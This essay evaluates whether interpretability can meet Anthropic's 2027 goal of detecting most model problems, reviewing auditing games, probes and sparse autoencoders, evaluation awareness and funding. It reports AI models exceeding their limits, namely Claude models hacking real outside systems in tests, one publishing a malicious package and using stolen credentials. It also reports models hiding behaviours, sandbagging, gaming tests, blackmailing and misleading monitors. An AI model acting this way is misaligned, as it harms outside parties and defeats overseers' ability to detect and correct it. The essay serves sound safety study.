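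He softened his claim that auditing for deception was "out of reach", saying only that it was much simpler without interpretability. He still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat more conventional methods at a practical task on a realistic model. His priorities had not changed, and he had co-founded the French Center for AI Safety to pursue them. This was all before the 2025 results that defenders of interpretability now cite against him.

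By 2026 interpretability researchers were making Casper's criticism themselves. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues that the field should judge explanations partly by what they enable people to do. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) writes that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action". He proposes a system that would let someone such as a doctor ask why a model behaved as it did and tell it what to correct, without knowing how the model works. He doesn't conclude that the effort belongs elsewhere.

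## What would count as meeting the 2027 goal

Anthropic's goal is that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Each part of that phrase has one reading that is easy to meet and another that is hard to meet, so Anthropic could say it had met the goal and a critic could say it had failed, without either getting a fact wrong. Amodei may not have been able to be more precise in his April 2025 essay. In the same essay, he advised governments against requiring companies to scan their models yet, because it was unclear what a law should require them to do.

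### "Reliably"

A reliable method finds real problems without raising too many false alarms. Its detection rate is the share of real problems it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless behaviours it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real problems.

Suppose researchers plant 40 problems in various models and an interpretability tool finds 36 of them. The detection rate is 90%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%. A tool that misses more than one problem in five on average could get this result with some luck. If the tool found 360 problems out of 400, the interval would narrow to about 87% to 93%.

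Now suppose the researchers use the same tool to check 10,000 behaviours of a new model, of which 10 are real problems. The tool still detects 90% of the problems, and it wrongly flags 1% of the other behaviours.

| Illustrative example | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problems | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless behaviours | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

Only 9 of the roughly 109 alarms are real, a precision of about 8%. The tool is no worse than before, but real problems are now so rare that a small error rate on harmless behaviours swamps them. If b is the share of behaviours that are real problems, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then:

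precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F)

To make half of the alarms real, the researchers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on how long it takes to check an alarm. If a person can check one in an hour, all 109 would take less than three weeks, which is little work for finding nine serious faults. If each alarm needs a month of causal experiments, one person would need nine years to check them all.

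Anthropic has already had to make this choice for its biological-weapons filters, which block dangerous requests. In a 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei said he wanted zero tolerance for this threat. He wrote that even after months of work on the filters, "having very low false negatives [misses] means having significant false positives [false alarms]". Biologists joke about how much harmless work the filters block. Amodei accepted these false alarms to guard against biological weapons, but he has not said how many he would accept from interpretability.

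### "Detect"

Amodei's argument for interpretability requires finding a fault before the model does harm, and preferably before its release, but the goal as worded would also cover finding it afterwards. For example, on 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders during tests of its hacking ability. The company had detected them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan was useful, but it came after the harm and didn't require looking inside the model.

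Speed matters too, because the goal covers only what interpretability "can" do, not how quickly. A method that takes a team of experts two months can still detect a fault, but customers may have been using the model for weeks by then. Anthropic warned in a February 2026 goal, which it later moved to the archive page *Previous goals* (2026), that using interpretability on a new frontier model could take longer than the time available before its first release.

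It is also unclear how much of the detection must come from interpretability. A tool could meet the goal while adding almost nothing to ordinary testing. Suppose ordinary testing finds 35 of the 40 planted problems, and an interpretability tool finds the same 35 and one more. The tool has detected 90% of the problems, but auditors without it would have missed only one more. A second tool might find only eight problems, including all five that ordinary testing missed. A developer should prefer the second tool, even though it would fail the goal.

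A fair test would therefore report both how many problems interpretability found and how many of these no other method found.

### "Most"

"Most" literally means more than half. In the example with 40 planted problems, a tool would need to find only 27 for the lower end of the confidence interval to be above 50%. Few people would call a model safe after an audit that missed 13 of the 40 problems, so a tool that only just met the literal goal would fall well short of the reliable check that Amodei wants before AI becomes too powerful.

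The harder question is what to count. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, has a list of possible sources of misalignment that could serve as a starting point:

- Direct misalignment, where training rewards the bad behaviour itself. For instance, a model might learn to write code that passes particular tests without solving the problem.
- Emergent misalignment, where training rewards one kind of bad behaviour and the model generalises to others.
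- Pretraining misalignment, which a model picks up in the first stage of its training and later stages fail to remove. Anthropic believes this is why Claude models have resorted to blackmail.
- Proxy misalignment, where each training example looks harmless but the examples together teach the wrong lesson.
- Deceptive alignment, where the model hides its misaligned reasoning and deliberately produces data that looks benign.

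Anthropic expects direct and emergent misalignment to leave detectable signs in the training data or training tasks, so auditors may be able to find both without examining the model's internals. A tool that recognised everything except deceptive alignment would cover four of the five sources, which meets the standard of "most", but it would miss the problem that is Amodei's main reason for looking inside models.

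The list is also too short for the goal as he worded it, because "model problems" could include jailbreaks and invented facts, which have little to do with misalignment. If an auditor counts every instance, common and minor faults will dominate the total, but if the auditor weights faults by the harm they could do, a few rare ones will dominate it. The same tool could detect most problems by one measure and very few by the other, so the choice of list may matter more than the quality of the tool.

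### "Problems"

When researchers plant 40 problems in a model and a tool finds 36, they know it missed four. The tool's detection rate is the share of all the problems that it found. Researchers can't calculate that rate for a new model because they don't know how many problems the tool missed.

A tool may not find natural problems as often as it finds planted ones. People can plant only problems they have thought of. They often do so through brief extra training on a narrow set of examples, which may leave a clearer trace than a fault that develops over a whole training run. Researchers may also improve their tool by practising on the same planted problems, which then no longer test it independently.

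It also matters which models are tested. Anthropic had tried to produce misaligned versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. It warned that Mythos Preview's much greater capability "significantly limits our confidence" in applying the result to that model. The experiment tested how easily misalignment arises, but the same problem applies to results about how easily auditors can find it.

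A planted fault may also be harder to find than most natural ones, because a red team can train the model to conceal it. If a method detects 90% of planted faults, its detection rate on natural ones could therefore be higher or lower.

Auditors could try to estimate how many problems they have missed the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by comparing two catches. Suppose one team finds 20 problems in a model, another team working separately finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. A simple estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. But this assumes that the problems one team missed are no harder for the other team to find than the ones it caught. If some problems are hard for everyone to find, as a model's deliberate deception might be, the true number is higher.

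Sometimes a scan misses an incident simply because it didn't include the relevant transcripts, however accurate it was on the rest. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic discovered that its July scan of 141,000 transcripts had left out a set from tests with internet access. The omitted transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts.

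Anthropic mostly describes the chance of unknown problems in words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". It relies on four lines of argument, including an alignment assessment that uses interpretability. None of the four leads Anthropic to a rating stronger than "unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how independent they are. The company also concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment which appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

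The same report raised Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Verbal ratings are probably more honest than a precise figure nobody could defend, but they don't let anyone check whether a method detects most problems.

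### "By 2027"

"By 2027" normally means before the year starts, which gave Anthropic about 20 months from the date of the essay. People also use the phrase loosely to mean at some point in 2027, which would have given the company up to 32 months.

The extra year matters because AI systems might plausibly be able to do all the work of large, top-tier research teams "as soon as early 2027", according to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026), a public list of safety goals. If so, a tool that arrives in December 2027 could meet the goal on the looser reading and still be most of a year late for the systems it was supposed to check.

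### The goal Anthropic did publish, and then retired

The Roadmap once contained the nearest thing to a formal version of the 2027 goal. Anthropic introduced the Roadmap in February 2026 with a new edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. In *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Duffy and Eadicicco (2026) quote the company describing the Roadmap's contents as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" rather than hard commitments. Anthropic accepted that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, but as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

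Anthropic's alignment goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", had a deadline of 1 October 2026. It was named after the document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. As part of this goal, Anthropic would use interpretability in its alignment assessments to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It would also try hard to find flaws in its own arguments that its models were safe, probably by testing its methods on models it had deliberately made misaligned. Anthropic was highly confident that it could do the other parts of this work, but only moderately confident about the interpretability parts.

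This public goal settled several things that Amodei had left open. Anthropic would assess any significantly more capable model before releasing it to the public, interpretability would work alongside other methods, and the deadline was an exact date. But it set no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and it was much less demanding than Amodei's goal. A method that gave auditors one good clue would arguably provide "meaningful signal" even if it missed most of a model's problems.

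On 19 October Anthropic reported on the goal and retired it in that form without declaring it met or missed, saying it wanted to think more about which goals are most effective for alignment. It wrote that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all its recent system cards included evidence from it. The company had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models and published the findings, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It did not address the most interesting part of the goal, which was whether interpretability had revealed anything that behavioural methods missed.

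In the Roadmap, Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" weakening goals on the grounds that it can't carry them out. Retiring the goal doesn't clearly break this promise, since Anthropic gave a different reason and the shortfall it admitted was in the testing. But the only new alignment goal it set that day was to keep the public version of Claude's Constitution up to date. The closest remaining goal, due on 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of Anthropic's AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. That could catch a misbehaving model, but it wouldn't require anyone to understand the model's internal computations.

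Anthropic can write a goal that people can check. On the same day, it announced that it had met another goal, which was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays people to report them. It had chosen that comparison in advance. Its automated system attacked three generations of the company's biological-weapons filters with eight questions each, and matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 cases. Anthropic judged the results itself, but readers could see what it had counted as success.

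In a similar test for interpretability, outsiders could plant problems in models, chosen from a list fixed in advance. Auditors with and without access to the models' internals would then look for the problems, and Anthropic would publish each group's detection and false alarm rates. Anthropic could at least fail such a test, though passing it would not prove anything about problems that arise naturally.

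### No official verdict

Anthropic does not appear to have published an assessment of the 2027 goal. The Roadmap of 19 October doesn't mention it. The first aim in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), a self-assessment, is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". This is far more ambitious than detecting most problems, but a company could in principle achieve it without interpretability. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, writes that the report will be annual, so the next edition would be an obvious place to report on the goal.

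The silence is weak evidence of failure. Anthropic has until the end of 2027 on the looser reading of the date, and a company is not obliged to report on a remark its chief executive made in an essay. But if Anthropic waits until then to define "reliably", "most" and "problems", it will be choosing the definitions after seeing the results.

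## What audits with interpretability have found

The best-known auditing game is the experiment with a planted fault that Amodei cited as a sign of progress. Anthropic had reported it a month earlier, in March 2025. The company's researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded it, then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

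Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but four teams are too few to give a useful detection rate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 95%. The count also doesn't show how much interpretability helped. Amodei wrote only that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools, and a team may succeed through skill or luck. Nobody can rerun the game with the same people, since they now know the answer.

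Another auditing game in 2025 gives some reason to look beyond a model's outputs. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests. This alone doesn't show that looking inside the models would have worked.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor, because an agent can start afresh as often as researchers like. For it to audit, they trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each version plays a fictitious AI called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary conversations. Others depend on the circumstances. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses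 policy.

Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way. The models often confessed when asked, which a competent schemer wouldn't do, so the researchers trained them to hide the behaviour. The milder version of this training used example answers that gave nothing away, and the stronger version also penalised confessions.

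The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another AI model judged at least one of them correct. The researchers ran 16 investigations of each model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
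|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Giving the model raw text to continue, with a helper AI writing the prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper AI | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with a helper AI | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internal activity. They added nothing when the agent had to write the prompts itself, but helped a lot when a second AI model supplied varied prompts.

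White-box tools helped only on the easiest targets. On models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, the five white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same secrecy training. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered success by three to four percentage points.

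A tool can mislead the auditor. When the researchers steered a model towards honesty, it often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, and the auditing agent wasted time on false leads. Steering had worked well on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where Anthropic's researchers already suspected that the model recognised its tests and could choose a steering direction to target that. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong has to choose a general direction such as honesty, which in this test was worse than having no tool.

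### Good clues that led nowhere

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, but they helped a lot in one case. Some versions of PRISM-4 express scepticism about AI regulation when they discuss specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 investigations of one such model with chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared.

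Auditors are supposed to use interpretability this way, following an internal clue to a question that nobody would otherwise have asked. But two of the black-box tools each succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of the same model. The best white-box tool for this model succeeded in 14. It was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

No white-box tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. The method that worked was making the model write the user's messages. It invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different AI companies. The white-box tools probably failed partly because most of them read the model's activity on 50 general questions, which gave it no occasion to favour Anthropic's staff.

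The agent also contributed to the failures. One model it investigated cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code to fit the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. It also misread black-box evidence, mistaking another model's growing enthusiasm for sycophancy even though summaries of that model's conversations described the enthusiasm directly. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help to use their tools well, so the figures probably underestimate what a good auditor could do.

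Other features of the test made it easier than a real audit, which raised the figures. The agent knew somebody had planted a behaviour and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The planted behaviours may also have left unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an AI agent that exploited such traces by comparing a model's internal activity before and after extra training. The agent inferred the subject of the training significantly more accurately than methods that could only prompt the model. A developer could make the same comparison because it has earlier versions of its models, but an outside auditor might not have them.

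How the researchers had trained a model affected the agent's success at least as much as which tool the agent had. Averaged across tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group of models and 22.2% of investigations of the hardest. The models in the hardest group had learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. On those models, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

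### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind had reached a similar conclusion about sparse autoencoders almost a year earlier. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on its interpretability team reported an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They were most interested in prompts unlike their training data, because a safety monitor has to handle requests nobody has seen before.

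Their simple alternative was a linear probe. It takes the model's activations, x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Training sets the weights and the constant b so that harmful prompts get high scores. A probe built on a sparse autoencoder is trained the same way, but it uses the strengths of features instead of raw activations. It did worse than the ordinary probe, although it could have generalised better, since a classifier that relies on a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training examples. One possible reason for the worse result is that the autoencoder's approximate reconstruction loses information that the ordinary probe can use.

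The result was evidence against sparse autoencoders but not against white-box methods in general, because a linear probe also uses the model's internal activity. Smith and colleagues concluded that linear probes took little compute and worked very well.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a peer-reviewed study. In each kind of difficult condition they tried, probes built on sparse autoencoders did worse on average across their datasets than logistic regression, a standard simple classifier. The researchers also found simple methods that did about as well as the autoencoders at other jobs where the autoencoders had seemed promising, such as spotting poor-quality datasets and misleading correlations. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and Google DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent. Kantamneni and colleagues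 accept that sparse autoencoders may be useful for tasks they did not test.

Researchers have no list of a real model's true features to check their results against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data from features they had chosen. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real models may be easier or harder than the artificial data, so an auditor can't assume the same figure applies. But if it were anywhere near that low, an auditor could inspect every feature in the dictionary and still miss most of what the model represents.

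These studies fit Google DeepMind's view that sparse autoencoders are better for getting ideas than for detecting a known property. OpenAI's discovery of a "toxic persona" feature and the clue about AI regulation both came from autoencoders, and neither required a complete list of features.

### Models that recognise the test

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still the clearest case in which looking inside a model changed the result of a real audit. The model misbehaved in about 8% of cases after researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers eventually concluded that this was not malicious.

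Steering let Anthropic's researchers keep the same tests and weaken the model's ability to recognise them. More realistic tests would each have had to fool a model that was good at recognising tests. The 8% is only a rough estimate of how the model would behave if it suspected nothing. The true rate could be higher, because steering only partly suppressed the recognition, or lower, because changing a model's activity can disturb its behaviour in other ways. A careful experiment therefore has to compare the chosen direction with unrelated directions of the same strength.

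Anthropic now uses interpretability to measure evaluation awareness and reports the results in its system cards. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reads the transcripts from an audit, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, reached that score in 43% of transcripts. The figures were 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

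These figures appear in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which criticises the company for saying very little about how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. This omission is important because the 43% would be the same whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The model would look safer if it behaved better because it recognised a test, and more dangerous if it took more risks because it thought nothing was real.

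In the scoring method, the judge uses internal readings to decide whether the awareness was connected to a choice, but only an experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 can show that the choice depended on the awareness.

The scores can still show something that behavioural tests alone would miss, because models don't always write down that they suspect a test. Denar's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, says the 5.2 models also voice this suspicion more often than Anthropic's other recent models. Anthropic says this makes their real-world behaviour harder to judge, and it expects the problem to grow. The company also found that Mythos 5.2 was better at concealment than earlier Claude models in several tests, especially when its reasoning was hidden from oversight, though it was still poor at it in absolute terms.

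Anthropic continued to rate the risk from misalignment as "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees, but complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then judges the categories of risk by "vibes". Somebody still has to use judgment to weigh the white-box scores along with the rest of the evidence, with no stated rule for how a score of 43% should affect the rating.

System cards also include interpretability analyses of bad behaviour that testers have already seen. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Testers discovered this by watching what the model did, and Anthropic said its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions broke the rules. This is useful because carelessness and knowingly breaking rules may need different remedies.

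### A place to look for deliberate reasoning

In July 2026 Anthropic published research that might eventually help auditors decide where in a model to look. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that language models have a set of internal representations that they can put into words and use for deliberate reasoning. This resembles what some neuroscientists call a global workspace in people, the small part of brain activity that a person can describe and control. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example of planning where to go shopping, which a person can do deliberately, whereas adjusting one's posture mostly happens unnoticed.

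They looked for these representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so people outside Anthropic can at least try the technique. It adds that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

If scheming requires deliberate reasoning, and a model does that reasoning in a workspace, an auditor could search a much smaller part of the model and might catch plans that the model never writes down. But a harmful tendency that works more like a reflex could lie outside the workspace. The research explains something about how models reason, but whether it helps auditors find hidden faults still needs to be tested with the kind of comparison that Sheshadri and colleagues made.

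### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The four incidents in which Claude models hacked outsiders were a harder test of Anthropic's audits than any planted behaviour, because nobody had designed them. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a secret. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

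Anthropic found the incidents by having AI agents search the text of transcripts, not by looking inside its models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company began its review after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. When Anthropic later widened the search, it first looked for simple signs such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that contained them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

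Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other AI labs to do similar reviews. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case found by an outside organisation. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests.

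Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. This gap affects interpretability as much as behavioural testing, because no tool can detect reasoning that has not yet occurred in the model. Anthropic has since added such an exercise but expects that other gaps remain.

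### What looking inside explained afterwards

Mythos 5's actions worried Anthropic most. The model's task was to hack a fictional company, and it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, so that the target would install it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its chain of thought, the model kept describing the internet as a simulation.

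At first Anthropic believed this explanation and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It later said that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Most of the evidence that changed its mind came from black-box experiments.

In one of these, the researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise the signs of a real system, but the course it had already taken seemed to bias how it interpreted them.

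The researchers also replayed parts of the transcript with details changed. When they strengthened the evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of runs in which its output described the internet as real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with its plan just as often, in about 45% of runs. It dropped the plan only when told outright that the server was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

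A reminder of which systems the task covered stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. This suggests that the model's tendency to continue what it was already doing was part of the cause.

Anthropic then examined the model's internal activity for signs of doubt that did not appear in its written output. One of its tools, the template lens, measures how closely a model's activity resembles its average activity just before a particular word. In text where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the lens detected signs of words such as "perhaps" and "probably" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text without that description.

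The other tool was a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's internal activity in a paragraph of text. Of 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, 44 (19%) came with a description suggesting that the environment was real. But these descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would suggest a real environment for a model that had no doubts.

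The researchers found a weaker signal in the answers Mythos 5 gave when they interrupted the replayed transcript to question it. In 103 of 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless, the tool's descriptions consistently suggested that the model was rationalising, for example by building a justification for continuing. But the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so the tool may only have been describing that text.

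Another of the four incidents involved an unreleased research model. The researchers asked it whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. It usually said no and then continued anyway, mostly by arguing that the target was simulated. They found consistent signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, and none in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison makes the signal more believable, but how much more depends on the size of the comparison group. At a rate of 10 in 210, a group of 15 answers would contain no example about half the time by chance.

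Anthropic calls the white-box evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive by itself and only weakly suggestive. It says it trusts the chain of thought and answers to questions more, because researchers have more experience with them. This preference is surprising here, since the chain of thought had just misled the company. But the experiments that corrected the mistake mostly changed the model's input and observed its responses, and they needed no access to its internals.

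The investigation did not find a root cause in training either. Anthropic suspects that models learn recklessness by exploiting flawed training tasks, and it found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. These rates are hard to apply to real use because the newer models misbehaved only when they correctly described the environment as fake.

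Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, an AI model that reads transcripts, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the chain of thought led it to conclude that nothing was real. When the researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, without the chain of thought, it flagged about 50%.

Probes that detect hacking would have done well, flagging more than 40% of the turns in each of the three transcripts Anthropic checked. But they would also have flagged permitted work, because every model in these exercises was supposed to be hacking something. Anthropic turns its hacking classifiers off during such tests for this reason. The issue here was whether the model had permission to make an attack, and a probe can recognise an attack without distinguishing whether it was permitted.

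### Which tasks the evidence supports

Interpretability can explain some individual outputs well. In the Dallas study, researchers changed the model's internal activity and correctly predicted its new answer. This is still much better evidence than the investigation of Mythos 5, where natural language autoencoders only described what might have been happening in a transcript of almost 1,900 actions. As models do longer tasks, explaining an output increasingly means explaining hours of work, and the tools' explanations are least convincing for work of that length.

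The evidence also supports using interpretability to help debug a model, particularly when researchers already have a suspicion to test. With Sonnet 4.5, they suspected evaluation awareness, found a direction for it and measured what happened when they suppressed it. With Mythos 5, they got hints from the tools but relied mostly on other methods. Interpretability usually provides a clue that researchers can then check by experiment, so a tool that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if its clues are easy to check.

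The case for using interpretability to find unknown faults is much weaker. White-box tools have helped auditors discover planted behaviours, but in the largest comparison black-box tools did so more often, and white-box tools hindered auditors on the models with the stronger secrecy training. Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour is the best example from a real model, although the researchers had a good idea of where to look. A developer has reason to include interpretability in the search because it may occasionally find something other methods miss.

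None of these results is close to good enough to certify a model. In the earlier example, a model had a 10% chance of containing a serious fault. If an audit detects faults as often as the agent did in the hardest group of PRISM-4 models, a clean result lowers that chance only to about 8%. If it does as well as the best black-box tool did on the easiest group, with a success rate of 86.6%, the chance falls to about 1.5%. The auditor would not know which figure to use, because that depends on how well the model hides its faults.

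Anthropic does not rely on interpretability for this purpose. In its August 2026 risk report, it bases its case about misalignment on eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong covert abilities and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage if one misbehaved. The alignment assessment is part of the argument for only one of these claims.

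## What the promises have changed in funding and policy

A week before Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata works. Menlo Ventures, which led the $50 million round, wrote in *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) that this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning black-box networks into systems that people can understand and steer.

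That is a much weaker claim than the 2027 goal, since a bet can be worth making even if it will probably fail. The stake was also small, at $1 million or 2% of the round, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report on Goodfire's later dealings with OpenAI. Amodei's endorsement was probably worth more to Goodfire than his company's money.

### Money that came before the 2027 goal

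Much of the funding came too early for the 2027 goal to have caused it. Amodei and his co-founders made interpretability central to Anthropic when they started the company. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in February 2025, more than two months before his essay. It expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research in 21 areas, several of which involved studying or using a model's internals. It treated interpretability as one approach among many, which is closer to Nanda's portfolio than to relying on interpretability to provide a reliable scan.

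Goodfire's founders had also decided earlier what to work on. According to Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam left their previous company in 2023 because they thought reducing AI risks was the most important problem to work on. That December, Ho argued in a blog post that companies working on safety could grow much faster than nonprofits and raise money from different sources. Tom McGrath, who had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team, left Google in March 2024 and set out to make interpretability "useful".

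He was right about the money. Goodfire raised about $207 million in its first three rounds:

| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor | Main reason in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million | – | Lightspeed | Helping developers understand, edit and debug models |
| April 2025 | $50 million | $200 million | Menlo Ventures | Discomfort with black boxes that make important decisions |
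| February 2026 | $150 million | $1.25 billion | B Capital | Designing models deliberately and making scientific discoveries |

Goodfire's valuation rose more than sixfold in about ten months after Amodei's essay. Bold promises may have helped attract the money, but Goodfire also had its own work to show investors by then. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, its announcement of the 2026 round, lists partnerships with Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, a method that halved a language model's hallucinations, and a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease that Goodfire found by studying a model trained on biological data. The announcement doesn't mention the 2027 goal.

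Personal acquaintance also played a part. Work-Bench's *Goodfire Raises $150M Series B to Advance the Frontier of AI Interpretability* says the firm had known Ho for more than eight years and had backed his previous company. Such an investor might have supported him in a different business.

The money was also concentrated in one company, Goodfire. Contrary Research's August 2025 profile lists three other interpretability startups among its rivals and gives funding figures for two of them. Tilde had raised $8 million and Wisent at most £500,000. These figures, published four months after Amodei's essay, do not yet show that it had set off a general rush into interpretability.

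### What the investors were buying

Goodfire pitched its first investors on improving software development. 01net's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box of Generative AI* reproduces the company's August 2024 press release, in which a Lightspeed partner calls Goodfire's tools a "fundamental primitive" for building AI. The release also promised cheaper retraining and less trial and error with prompts, which customers could want even if they weren't worried about deceitful AI.

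Menlo's argument in 2025 was broader and more like Amodei's. Deedy Das, the partner who led the investment, asked whether readers would be comfortable on a plane if they didn't know how the autopilot behaved. He expected AI models to be everywhere, and thought people wouldn't accept black boxes making decisions that affect their lives.

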